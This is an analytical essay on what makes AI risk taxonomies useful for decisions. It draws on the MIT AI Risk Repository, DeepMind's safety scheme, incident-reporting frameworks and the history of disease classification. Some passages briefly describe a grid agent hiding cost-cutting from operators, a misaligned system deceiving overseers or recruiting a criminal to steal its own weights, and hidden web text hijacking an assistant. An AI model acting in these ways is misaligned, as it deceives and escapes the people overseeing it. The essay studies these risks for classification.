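# What makes an AI risk taxonomy useful for decisions: lessons from the classification of disease

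## What a risk taxonomy is for, and how diseases came to be classified

An AI risk taxonomy is a set of categories, with rules for placing cases in them, that people use to group and count the ways artificial intelligence can do damage. Governments, companies and universities have published dozens, nearly all since 2020. They overlap a good deal but sort risks differently, some by cause, others by the kind of harm, and others by who is in a position to act.

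Medicine has had the same disagreement for much longer. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains, grew out of lists that nineteenth-century statisticians drew up to count causes of death. Its makers have revised it eleven times since 1900, and the records of those revisions show the problems that particular choices of category caused.

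### Names, categories and axes

A nomenclature is a list of agreed names, while a taxonomy, or classification, puts the named things into groups. In *History of the Statistical Classification of Diseases and Causes of Death*, Moriyama, Loy and Robb-Smith (2011) explain that an alphabetical list of diseases is a nomenclature, and that it becomes a classification when someone arranges the diseases by their site in the body and their cause. A doctor wants a separate name for every condition she can tell apart, but a statistician who kept all those names would end up with thousands of counts, most of them tiny. In his 1978 article *The International Classification of Diseases*, Robert Israel says that a nomenclature makes a poor statistical classification because it names every condition separately.

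AI also has a naming problem. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, point out that "privacy" can mean keeping a model from leaking its training data or keeping citizens free from government surveillance. Agreed names would clear up that confusion, but deciding which of the two to deal with first requires groups that people can count and compare.

The terms hazard, incident, harm and risk also need defining. Suppose a hospital buys a program that recommends drug doses, and the developer trained it almost entirely on adults' records. The gap in the training data is a hazard, meaning a possible source of damage. If the program recommends an adult dose for a small child, that is an incident, meaning an event in which a hazard caused damage or nearly did. It is still an incident if a nurse notices and corrects the dose. If nobody notices and the child falls ill, the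 illness is the harm. "Risk" is the least precise of these terms. Slattery and colleagues borrow a definition from the Society for Risk Analysis, "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence". By that definition, the hospital is running a risk from the day it installs the program.

An axis is a property used to sort cases, and a category is one of the resulting groups. The hospital's incident belongs under unrepresentative training data when sorted by cause, and under physical injury when sorted by harm. The physical injury category also includes self-driving car crashes, which have almost nothing else in common with the incident. When sorted by responsibility, the incident could go under the developer, who chose the data, or under the hospital, which used the program on a children's ward without checking it.

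None of these placements is wrong. William Farr, the first medical statistician of the General Register Office in London, made the same point about diseases in 1856, in a passage that Israel reprints. "Classification is a method of generalization", Farr wrote, and so several classifications may be useful at once. A medical practitioner might divide diseases by whether they need medical or surgical treatment, an anatomist by the organs affected, and a medical jurist by how suddenly death came.

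### Four decisions and five tests

If Farr was right, a taxonomy can only be judged by how well it serves a purpose. A taxonomy is decision-useful when knowing a case's category improves a choice. Four kinds of choice come up repeatedly in work on AI risk. Funders and government agencies have to divide budgets, engineers have to choose safeguards for systems, regulators and courts have to assign responsibility, and somebody has to notice when one kind of incident is becoming more common.

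The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, keeps separate resources for questions of this sort: an expert survey on which risks matter most and who is responsible for them, a tracker of reported incidents, and a map of possible mitigations. In its guide, the initiative warns users to keep reported incidents apart from predicted risks. The incident tracker and the initiative's map of laws and policies both sort their material by categories of risk, so a badly drawn category in the original list would cause problems in both.

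Each of the four decisions can go wrong in its own way, and from those failures come five tests.

1. Categories point to different actions. Imagine a category called "unexpected output" that holds both the hospital's dosing error and an attack in which someone deliberately corrupted a model's training data. Broader data would prevent the dosing error, and tighter access control would prevent the attack. An engineer who learns only that a case is an "unexpected output" has learned nothing about what to build.
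2. Coders agree. A coder is a person who reads a case and assigns it a category. If one coder puts the dosing error under the developer and another puts it under the hospital, then who has to answer for it depends on who happened to open the file. Disagreement damages the other three decisions too, because it puts noise into every count.
3. Counts are large enough to read. When events happen independently of one another, chance alone moves a yearly count by roughly its square root. A category with 400 incidents a year will wander by about 20, or 5 percent. One with 4 incidents will wander by about 2, which is half of it, so a rise from 4 to 6 tells a regulator next to nothing.
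4. Versions can be compared. Categories have to change as knowledge does. But if a revision moves dosing errors from "physical injury" to "medical AI", the count of physical injuries falls on the day the new version takes effect, and a reader who does not know about the move will think that AI has become safer.
5. Rankings hold up when someone cuts the categories differently. Say that 100 incidents divide into 40 cases of fraud, 35 of discrimination and 25 of privacy loss. Fraud comes first. Now split fraud into cloned voices (15), phishing messages (15) and forged documents (10), and discrimination comes first, although nothing in the world has changed. A funder who gives the most money to the top category has let the drafting of the list set the budget.

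No taxonomy is likely to do well on all five, because some of them conflict. Narrow categories usually give more guidance on what to do, but they have smaller counts. The surest way to keep versions comparable is never to revise the taxonomy, but then new hazards eventually have no place in it. How much each shortcoming matters depends on the decision. An agency that sets its budget by last year's figures needs large counts and unbroken trends, while a company choosing safeguards for a single product can manage without them.

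### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The most thorough attempt to combine AI risk taxonomies is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. It holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, where a framework is any document that proposes a structured list of AI risks (Slattery et al., 2026). The initiative released the first version, with 43 frameworks, in August 2024 and the fourth in December 2025 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025).

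The team began with a systematic search in April 2024, which produced 17,288 records from databases, reference lists and expert suggestions. Reviewers screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned from their decisions and helped them judge when further screening would find little. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Recommendations over the following year and a half added 31 more. The 74 documents are 25 peer-reviewed articles, 26 preprints, 8 conference papers and 15 reports. The team excluded documents not in English and frameworks that cover a single industry, place or category of risk. It advises people with a narrow interest, such as medical diagnostics, to consider the specialised taxonomies.

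Five of the researchers then copied out every category and subcategory of risk in each document, keeping the original wording as far as they could. A hazard that ten frameworks list goes into the database ten times, so the number of different hazards must be a good deal smaller than the 1,725 entries.

The team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers try to code the material with an existing taxonomy, change the categories where entries do not fit, and repeat until the categories stop changing. The team had hoped for a single scheme but built two taxonomies, because the published frameworks were of two kinds whose categories did not fit together. One kind describes how, when or why a risk arises, and the other describes particular hazards and harms.

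For the Causal Taxonomy they started from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and reworked it over three rounds. A coder answers three questions about each entry:

- Entity: does the risk come from a decision or action by a human, or by an AI system?
- Intent: is the outcome an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- Timing: does the risk occur before or after deployment, that is, before or after the system goes into use?

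Each question also has an "other" answer, for entries that are ambiguous, don't address the question, or fit both options. Coders could answer for 1,480 entries, or 86 percent. Most of the rest gave too little information or did not describe a risk. Of the coded entries, 42 percent attribute the risk to the AI system and 38 percent to humans. Intentional and unintentional risks each account for 35 percent. Risks that occur after deployment account for 62 percent, and those that occur before it for 13 percent.

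The hospital's program shows why coders use "other" so often. The entity could be a human, since the developer chose the data, or the AI system, since it issued the recommendation. The risk could have arisen before deployment, with the data, or after it, with the dose. The coders' rule was to follow the source document rather than work out the true cause themselves. This keeps the coding faithful to the literature, but the same hazard can end up in different categories if two frameworks describe it in different words.

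The Domain Taxonomy began as a 2022 list of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. The taxonomy adds categories for AI system safety failures, attacks on AI systems, races between developers, and governance failures, which did not fit well in the original list. It has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The shares in the table below come from an earlier version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), as updated in 2025, when the database held 1,612 entries from 65 frameworks.

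| Domain | Subdomains | Share of entries | Share of frameworks that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 15% | 70% |
| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy through leaks or inference; security vulnerabilities and attacks | 12% | 68% |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem | 4% | 46% |
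| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 16% | 71% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy | 7% | 49% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% | 76% |
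| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 26% | 75% |

The average framework in that version covered 8 of the 24 subdomains. The narrowest covered one and the broadest 19. In 2026, with nine more frameworks in the database, Slattery and colleagues found the same average and a maximum of 20. A company that adopts a typical published framework as its checklist will leave out most of the subdomains that other frameworks cover. The least covered subdomains are AI welfare, which appears in 3 percent of frameworks, and risks from several AI systems interacting, in 7 percent.

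These percentages measure how often frameworks mention a risk. If five more groups publish lists that mention toxic content, its share goes up, whether or not more users are being harmed. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the database records neither likelihood nor severity, yet it comes close to treating the shares as a measure of danger. It suggests that regulators could address the share of risks that come from human decisions through training requirements, and the share that come from AI systems through technical standards. The initiative's survey of experts on which risks will cause the most severe harm provides some of this missing information.

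There is little evidence so far on how well coders agree. A single reviewer coded each entry and discussed it with the team where that seemed necessary. Two screeners compared their decisions at the start and agreed on 21 of 23 articles, but they were judging which articles to include, which is much easier than judging whether a risk comes from a human or a machine. Nobody has yet tested whether people outside the team would place new risks in the same categories.

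In the paper, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but on the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* swaps the two numbers. An analyst who merges a spreadsheet based on the paper with one based on the website, matching by number alone, will mix fraud with cyberattacks and weapons.

### The classification of disease

Statisticians who studied deaths faced the same confusion over names two centuries ago. From 1532 London had weekly Bills of Mortality, which listed burials with a cause of death decided by parish "searchers" after they viewed the body. By Farr's time the causes were listed alphabetically, from "abortives" to "worms". England passed a law on the registration of deaths in 1837. In the first annual report under the new system, in 1839, Farr complained that under the old one each disease had three or four names and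 each name was used for as many diseases. He thought uniform names mattered as much to his subject as "weights and measures in the physical sciences".

According to Moriyama and colleagues, Farr also went through the existing classifications of disease and found most of them too detailed for statistical use. A detailed scheme would give him numbers too small to draw inferences from, so he gave no separate heading to diseases that were rare in England. His own scheme had three classes. One held epidemic and endemic diseases, which he took as an index of how healthy a place was. Another held diseases that arise sporadically, most of them grouped by part of the body, and the last held deaths by violence. The group for each part of the body ended with a residual category for uncommon or ill-defined diseases. The General Register Office used this scheme for more than twenty years.

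Countries took longer to agree on a list. An international congress in 1853 asked Farr and Marc d'Espine of Geneva for a common one, but the two could not agree on what to sort by, and at the end of the 1880s most countries still had their own. Jacques Bertillon, chief of statistics for the city of Paris, produced the list that finally spread. He presented it in Chicago in 1893, after years of trials in French towns. It came in three lengths, of 44, 99 and 161 conditions, and each shorter list summarised the longer ones, so an office with few clerks could still compare its figures with those of an office with many. Bertillon also supplied a sort of medical dictionary, showing where each disease belonged, and rules for hard cases. Clerks were to classify what the doctor had written, not guess what he had meant, much as the coders of the AI repository do with their source documents.

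In 1898 the American Public Health Association proposed revising the list every ten years to keep up with medicine. The French government called the first revision conference in 1900, and others followed in 1909, 1920, 1929 and 1938. The list stayed short throughout, with 155 headings in the detailed version in 1929 and 200 in 1938.

The sixth revision, in 1948, was a much bigger change. Canada, Britain and the United States had each devised their own codes for illness, because a list of causes of death was little use for conditions that rarely kill. The new ICD covered illness and injury as well as death, in about 800 categories, and the newly founded WHO took it over. The revision also introduced a standard form on which doctors record the causes of a death. Official statistics count only the underlying cause, which is the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death,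 and the revision included rules for identifying it.

Hospitals, especially in the United States, then began using the ICD to index their records, and medical billing came to rely on it. These new users wanted more detail than statisticians did, and Moriyama and colleagues expect the classification to keep growing as such uses multiply. Revisions became less frequent. WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD)* lists the seventh, eighth and ninth revisions as taking effect in 1958, 1968 and 1979. ICD-10 followed in 1993, and ICD-11 took effect 29 years later, in 2022.

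ICD-11 has more than 17,000 diagnostic categories, and 132 countries are at various stages of implementing it, some of them early, according to WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026). WHO reported the same number of countries in May 2024, when only 14 countries and areas had begun to collect or report data with the new codes. WHO stopped maintaining ICD-10 in 2018, but countries may keep using it as long as they need to. WHO updates ICD-11 regularly and published the *ICD-11 2026 Release* (2026) in February.

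Governments use the resulting figures to follow causes of death over decades, to compare themselves with other countries and to plan health services. Payers use ICD codes to set lump sums for groups of similar patients, cancer registries use them to record the type and spread of tumours, and researchers use them to pool data from different countries. These uses also affect what the classification includes. According to WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation*, a category's inclusion depends on its usefulness for the ICD's various purposes and on sufficient evidence that the condition exists. The AI repository has a looser rule, which it needs because it covers dangers that may not have happened yet. An entry only has to describe a risk from a published framework, and no one has had to show that it would help with a decision.

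## The case for sorting risks by cause

People who sort AI risks by cause argue that this helps with decisions because prevention works by removing causes. Two cases with the same cause therefore need the same fix, even if the damage looks different, and cases that look alike may need quite different fixes.

A blackout that leaves a city without power for a night could have several causes involving AI. A hacker might have used an AI system to break into the grid's controls. An AI agent running the grid might have overloaded a line because its data didn't show that the line needed repair. An agent rewarded in training for cutting costs might have shut down reserve capacity and hidden this from the operators. Several power companies might each have handed more control to AI than their engineers liked, because rivals that did so could charge less. A list of harms would count all four cases as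 blackouts, but locking out hackers would have prevented only the first.

Developers can also use the same measures against very different harms. One person might use a cloned voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings, while another uses malware to lock a hospital's records. A company whose model helped with both can watch for suspicious requests, train the model to refuse them, and close the accounts that make them.

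### What each category calls for

Google DeepMind has built its safety plan around this idea. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) groups the routes to harm by whether similar safeguards would block them, so it separates them by which party, if any, is acting against the developer's wishes. The hacker and the neglected power line in the table are examples from the paper.

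| Area | What it covers | The blackout | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | A hacker uses AI to attack the grid | Protect the model from theft, restrict access, monitor use, train the model to refuse |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | The agent hides its cost-cutting from the operators | Better oversight during training; after that, treat the model as an untrusted insider, with monitoring and limited permissions |
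| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | The agent overloads a line that needs repair | Ordinary safety engineering: testing, release in stages, automatic checks on actions, no use where the stakes are extreme |
| Structural risks | Harm from many people, organisations or systems interacting, which a change in any one of them would not have prevented | Power companies hand over control to keep up with each other | New norms and institutions, often different for each risk |

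Much depends here on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. A system counts as knowing if the reason for the bad output lies in the system or its training, rather than in outside circumstances that nobody told it about. Their example of a mistake is an ordinary joke about death that turns out to be in terrible taste because the user is at a funeral.

The hospital's dosing program could be a case of misalignment or a mistake. Suppose the nurse enters the child's age and the program still recommends an adult dose because it learned from adults' records. The case is then probably misalignment, and the developer should retrain the program. If the form has no box for age, the case is a mistake, and the hospital should add one. Knowing the cause settles the remedy, but the coder can't determine the cause from an incident report that contains only "adult dose recommended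 for child."

This definition of misalignment is broad enough to cover both loan software that turns down minority applicants too often and a future system that deceives its overseers in pursuit of a long-term plan. Shah and colleagues group these cases because people with all the information available to the system could spot the fault in either one. But a bank with a biased loan model and a laboratory worried about deception would spend their money on different things, and Shah and colleagues accept that misalignment is harder to find and fix when a system pursues long-term goals.

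DeepMind's team used the scheme to set its own priorities. Its paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes because ordinary engineering practice already makes severe harm from them unlikely, and it leaves out structural risks because a developer can do little about them alone.

Shah and colleagues nonetheless say that "this is not a categorization", because the areas overlap and leave gaps. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In such cases, they advise applying the safeguards for both areas. That works for an engineer, who can install both, but a statistician still has to decide where to count the case.

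Separating misalignment from misuse also makes it easier to see that reducing one can increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. A system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a terrorist. They think that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. But an agency that funded work on misalignment and judged it only by its effect on misalignment could increase the risk of misuse without noticing. The trade-off would be hard to see on a list of harms, where both causes might fall under "mass casualties".

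The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to write for governments, has broader categories. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide risks into three groups:

- Malicious use, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm. It covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions, where systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways. It covers unreliable systems and loss of control.
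- Systemic risks, which come from widespread use of AI across society and the economy. It covers effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

"Malfunctions" covers most of what DeepMind separates into mistakes and misalignment, so it includes both a chatbot that invents a legal citation and a system that escapes human control. A policymaker told only that a case was a malfunction would not know whether to ask for more testing or for a way to contain the system. However, the report makes no policy recommendations. It presents the categories as a way to analyse how harm comes about, and describes them as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

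Manipulation illustrates the overlap because it belongs in all three groups. The report lists it under malicious use, but the chapter also describes companion apps that foster dependence because developers tuned them to keep users engaged, possibly without intending harm. It adds that manipulative content could erode public trust as it spreads, and could help an AI system evade oversight.

According to a footnote in the report, "systemic" has a different meaning in the EU's AI Act, where it refers to general-purpose models that pose risks of large-scale harm. The report classifies a terrorist's use of AI to plan a biological attack as malicious use, but it could well be a systemic risk under the Act. A compliance officer who matched the two documents by their headings would therefore misclassify such risks.

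An earlier scheme treated competition as a category of its own. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside named four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The race and the organisational risks concern the conditions under which people build AI. The 2026 report has no category for these conditions. Bengio and colleagues discuss the pressure to put speed ahead of safety under risk management, as one reason AI risks are hard to manage.

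### Tuberculosis and syphilis

In the nineteenth century, William Farr's critics argued for classifying diseases by cause. According to Moriyama and colleagues, Marc d'Espine objected that Farr's grouping by part of the body would split the counts for diseases such as tuberculosis and syphilis, which attack many organs.

A labourer may die of tuberculosis in the lungs, a woman of tuberculosis in the spine, and a child of tuberculosis in the lining of the brain. A strict grouping by organ would count these deaths separately, under respiratory, bone and nervous diseases. An official looking for the largest threats to the city would find three modest numbers and might act on none of them. D'Espine saw this problem well before 1882, when Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes tuberculosis.

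Farr and d'Espine submitted rival lists to the international congress in Paris in 1855. D'Espine grouped diseases by their nature, as gouty, herpetic, haematic (of the blood) and so on. Farr had five groups: epidemic diseases, constitutional diseases, local diseases arranged by part of the body, developmental diseases, and deaths directly due to violence. The president of the committee that discussed the lists said the grouping mattered less than having a list of diseases common enough to be worth counting. The congress adopted a compromise list of 139 items, but few countries seem to have used it.

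D'Espine was right about tuberculosis, but his categories did not last, because medicine gave up the theories behind headings like "gouty" and "herpetic". Jacques Bertillon, who presented his list in 1893, observed that groupings by the nature of disease tended to lose their meaning over time, while the individual diseases stayed recognisable. So he took his main headings from parts of the body, as Farr had, but he kept tuberculosis, syphilis and cancer as single categories and subdivided each by site. A reader could find the total deaths from tuberculosis or the deaths from one form of it.

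Until 1938, two late forms of syphilis were listed among the nervous diseases. Tabes dorsalis destroys nerves in the spinal cord, and general paralysis destroys the brain. Both appear years, often decades, after infection. The fifth revision moved them to syphilis, even though a committee had decided in 1927 that it was too early to give causes more weight across the whole list.

Suppose a large city records 60 deaths a year under syphilis and 1,100 under nervous diseases, 60 of them from general paralysis and tabes dorsalis. A health official is deciding whether to pay for clinics that treat syphilis early. While those two diseases are classed as nervous diseases, the syphilis heading shows only half of the deaths that the clinics might prevent. After they are moved to the syphilis heading, it shows all 120.

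The move also makes it easier to see whether the clinics work. Suppose they eventually halve every kind of death from syphilis. Under the old arrangement, the syphilis count falls from 60 to 30 and the nervous disease count from 1,100 to 1,070. The second drop would go unnoticed, because chance alone shifts a count of 1,100 by about 33 a year. Under the new arrangement, the whole effect appears as an obvious drop in the syphilis count, from 120 to 60.

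An official who knew that both conditions were syphilis and had the detailed figures could have added them up herself. The revision gave the combined total to everyone who didn't know this or who looked only at the totals. Where possible, it also gave separate headings to the diseases it moved, so that people could still work out the old totals.

Tuberculosis and syphilis were unusually well suited to classification by cause. Tabes dorsalis and the other conditions grouped under syphilis all require the infection, so preventing it prevents them all. Few causes of AI harm are like that. Misuse comes closest, since by definition it requires someone who means harm, and anything that keeps such people away from a dangerous capability helps across the whole category. "Malfunction" is more like "nervous disease", because it specifies where the trouble appeared, in the AI system, but not how it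 began.

### Accident, misuse and the Uber crash

In 2019 the usual way to sort AI risks by cause was to divide them into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both words tend to describe only the last step before the harm, when a person misused the technology or a system did something unintended. People then focus on measures aimed at that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culpable users, although there may have been better chances to intervene earlier.

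Their main example is the crash in early 2018 in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a technical accident and call for better software. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

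The disabled emergency brake, the decision to disable it, the engineers' worries about their unit, and the competition between companies all caused the death. Each cause has a different possible remedy, from a rule that emergency brakes must stay on to a liability law that makes the trade-off too expensive. Most disasters have several causes like this. To handle this, ICD coders count only the underlying cause, which is at the start of the chain. A coder who can choose only "accident" or "misuse" records the end of the chain.

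Zwetsloot and Dafoe also describe harm that involves neither an accident nor misuse. If AI helps one country track another's missiles and submarines, the second country may fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pushed to strike first in a crisis, even though every AI system involved has worked as its makers intended. They compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

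David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, put the objection more angrily in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He thinks most existential risk from AI, the danger that it destroys humanity or its future, is structural, as with climate change. Hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Krueger argues that calling the result an accident excuses developers who should have known better, and that calling it misuse suggests a supervillain.

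Some replies were about the wording. Rohin Shah, later lead author on DeepMind's 2025 paper, answered that people do blame a company for accidents with its products, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. He thought "structural" was the word that suggested nobody had done wrong. Steven Byrnes defended the distinction. He said newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone tend to assume that somebody would have to want it to, and they need a word for the case where nobody does. Krueger later explained that he objected mainly to treating "accident" and "misuse" as the only options.

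Byrnes has the stronger argument about safeguards, because measures against hostile users do little about a system that its well-meaning owner can't control. Krueger has the stronger argument about responsibility, because two categories leave no room for people who saw a danger and went ahead, as the Uber engineers may have done. The law does have room for them, and a comment on the post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists the legal grades: intent, a known side effect, recklessness (a known chance of harm), negligence (a chance of harm that the person should have known about) and accident.

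A regulator deciding whom to punish would find that scale more useful than two categories, but would need evidence of what people knew at the time. Published descriptions of AI risks often omit even basic information about intent. In the 2025 version of the MIT repository, Slattery and colleagues had to code intent as "other" for 31 percent of entries.

### Adding a category for structure

The obvious reply to Krueger is to add a third category. DeepMind's scheme has one for structural risks, and the MIT repository has a subdomain for competitive dynamics. This gives a place to cases like the missile tracking, which had none before, but it helps less with cases like the Uber crash.

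DeepMind defines harm as structural only if a change in one person's behaviour would not have prevented it. That crash is not structural by this definition, because one engineer would have prevented it by resisting the pressure and leaving the brake on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask instead whether the level of risk would have fallen. It probably would not have fallen much, since the next engineer would have faced the same pressure. Two coders could therefore agree on every fact and still classify the case differently, depending on whether they considered this crash or crashes of this kind.

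The structural category is also too broad to point to any one action. The examples in Shah and colleagues include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, surveillance that keeps dictators in power, attacks that nobody can trace, and the possibility that AI systems are conscious. A regulator who learns that a case is structural learns only that there is no single culprit, which makes this close to a residual category. DeepMind can reasonably leave such problems to others, but a government that adopted the scheme and its priorities would have no one else to handle them.

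Competition is especially hard to confine to one category because it mostly causes harm through the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competitive pressure often works through other mechanisms rather than setting off a catastrophe as a separate event. There is also some experimental evidence that competition makes people less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simulated race made more unsafe choices when they fell behind, though this doesn't show how much real companies compromise on safety.

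In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant reported changing their scores on reflection because competition can lead to quite severe harms, through corner-cutting on safety and pressure to deploy. Another considered competition a major factor in suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, since companies want to keep users talking. But someone classifying such a death would probably file it under overreliance or harmful content, not competition. This may partly explain why competitive dynamics makes up only 1 percent of the entries in the 2025 version of the repository, although 21 percent of the frameworks mention it.

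*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) avoids the problem by keeping three causes (misuse, misalignment and systemic risks) and separately listing "risk amplifiers", which it describes as making every kind of risk more likely and more severe. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* goes further and treats structure as a way of looking at any risk. On that view, it is useful to ask how much incentives contributed to a particular risk and how much changing them would reduce it, but it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

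Medicine handles background causes similarly. Overcrowding helps tuberculosis spread, but the ICD classifies the deaths under tuberculosis. An official who suspects overcrowding is to blame has to compare the housing figures with the death figures.

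## The case for sorting risks by the harm observed

An official can compare housing figures with tuberculosis deaths only if somebody has counted the deaths. People who sort AI risks by harm argue that counting has to come first for AI too, and that outsiders can usually see the damage long before anyone can explain it.

Published accounts of the Uber crash, for example, differ on its cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the emergency brake that engineers had switched off. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, blame the software, which struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognised the victim late. A coder who sorts by cause has to choose between these accounts or combine them, while one who sorts by harm records "death", which later findings will not change.

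For centuries, people counted deaths from disease by the harm they observed. According to Moriyama and colleagues, London's weekly bills gave a separate total for plague, based on what the parish searchers saw. Nobody identified the plague bacterium until 1894.

Harm is also what people want to prevent. A transport ministry choosing between safer junctions and stricter rules for self-driving cars needs to compare the deaths each would prevent. It can't make that comparison by cause, because "misalignment" doesn't apply to junctions. Harm categories can cover causes that nobody foresaw. A list of causes from 2015 would probably have had no heading for hidden text on a web page that hijacks an AI assistant. But if the assistant then emptied somebody's bank account, "financial loss" would have covered it.

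### What a coder writes down

Hoffmann and Frase developed their framework at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They drew on a year of coding about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news stories and other reports. Before calling something an AI harm, a coder has to find four things:

- an entity that suffered or could suffer, such as a person, a company or the natural environment
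- a "harm event", where harm definitely occurred, or a "harm issue", where it reasonably could have
- a direct link from the harm to the behaviour of a system
- a system that counts as AI.

The coder then decides whether the harm is tangible or intangible. Tangible harm is something a third party can observe and verify, such as a broken arm, lost income or a damaged car. Intangible harm includes discrimination, loss of privacy and psychological distress. Each type has its own categories, including "other", and organisations can add more.

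So the coder still has to consider causes, because the direct link requires that the harm would not have happened if the AI had been absent or had behaved differently. Hoffmann and Frase use this rule to exclude a 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless train hit a wall because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. But the coder only has to decide whether the AI's behaviour mattered. Hoffmann and Frase deliberately leave open how it mattered, so harm can qualify whether it involved a malfunction, a malicious user or a system that worked exactly as intended.

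It also leaves the definition of AI to whoever adopts it. In the version for the AI Incident Database, Hoffmann and Frase exclude a formula for kidney function because it was too simple to count as AI, although it underestimated the risk to Black patients and probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people. An organisation with a broader definition would include the formula, and its total for discrimination would differ from the database's for that reason alone.

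Severity and spread were still left for future work in 2023. The database version counts any injury as tangible harm, even scraped skin. A health agency could use such counts to see which kinds of harm occur, but it would need more information to divide a budget.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, wants governments to collect reports of AI incidents in a common format. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible items from four existing schemes, kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of them and added 19 others. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

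The question about the AI system's role comes third, well before severity (tenth) and type of harm (eleventh). People can tick more than one answer:

- the AI system was the main cause
- it played a smaller part
- it missed a problem that it should have caught
- people trusted it too much or deliberately misused it
- a developer, operator or user made a mistake
- it worked as intended but broke the law

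The fourth answer covers both a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment that an AI system suggests and someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. The doctor may need better training, while the other person may need to be prosecuted.

Questions about the training data and the model are optional, which makes sense if few people can answer them. But the date, the country and the name of the system are also optional. A regulator who wanted to know whether a harm was becoming more common would have to make the date mandatory, which Perset and colleagues allow.

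Schemes based on harm also disagree about what to do when harm nearly happens. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, explain that the database counts a near harm as an incident. CSET calls it a near-miss, provided that only luck or an unusual intervention prevented the harm. For the OECD it is a hazard. The hospital's dosing program would therefore produce these records:

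| What happened | AI Incident Database | CSET's version for that database | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child receives the adult dose and falls ill | Incident | Harm event | Incident |
| A nurse happens to notice the dose and corrects it | Incident | Near-miss, a kind of harm issue | Hazard |
| Testers find the fault before any patient is at risk | Issue | Harm issue | Hazard |

A comparison of the number of "incidents" in the database with the number in the OECD's records would include nurses' corrections in one count but not the other. Paeth and colleagues plan to align their "issues" with the OECD's "hazards".

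### How often coders can find the cause

The best evidence for sorting by harm comes from attempts to classify incidents by cause. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor built a taxonomy called Goals, Methods and Failures, which covers what a system was for, how its makers built it, and which technical faults led to the harm. They acknowledge that outsiders seldom know an incident's exact causes, so their coders mark every label as "known" or "potential".

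In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". A coder can learn from the news reports that the system's goal was translation, and from one of them that Facebook had recently switched to neural networks. But the coder has to infer a cause, such as too little training data in the man's dialect, from similar incidents and from what experts know about translation software.

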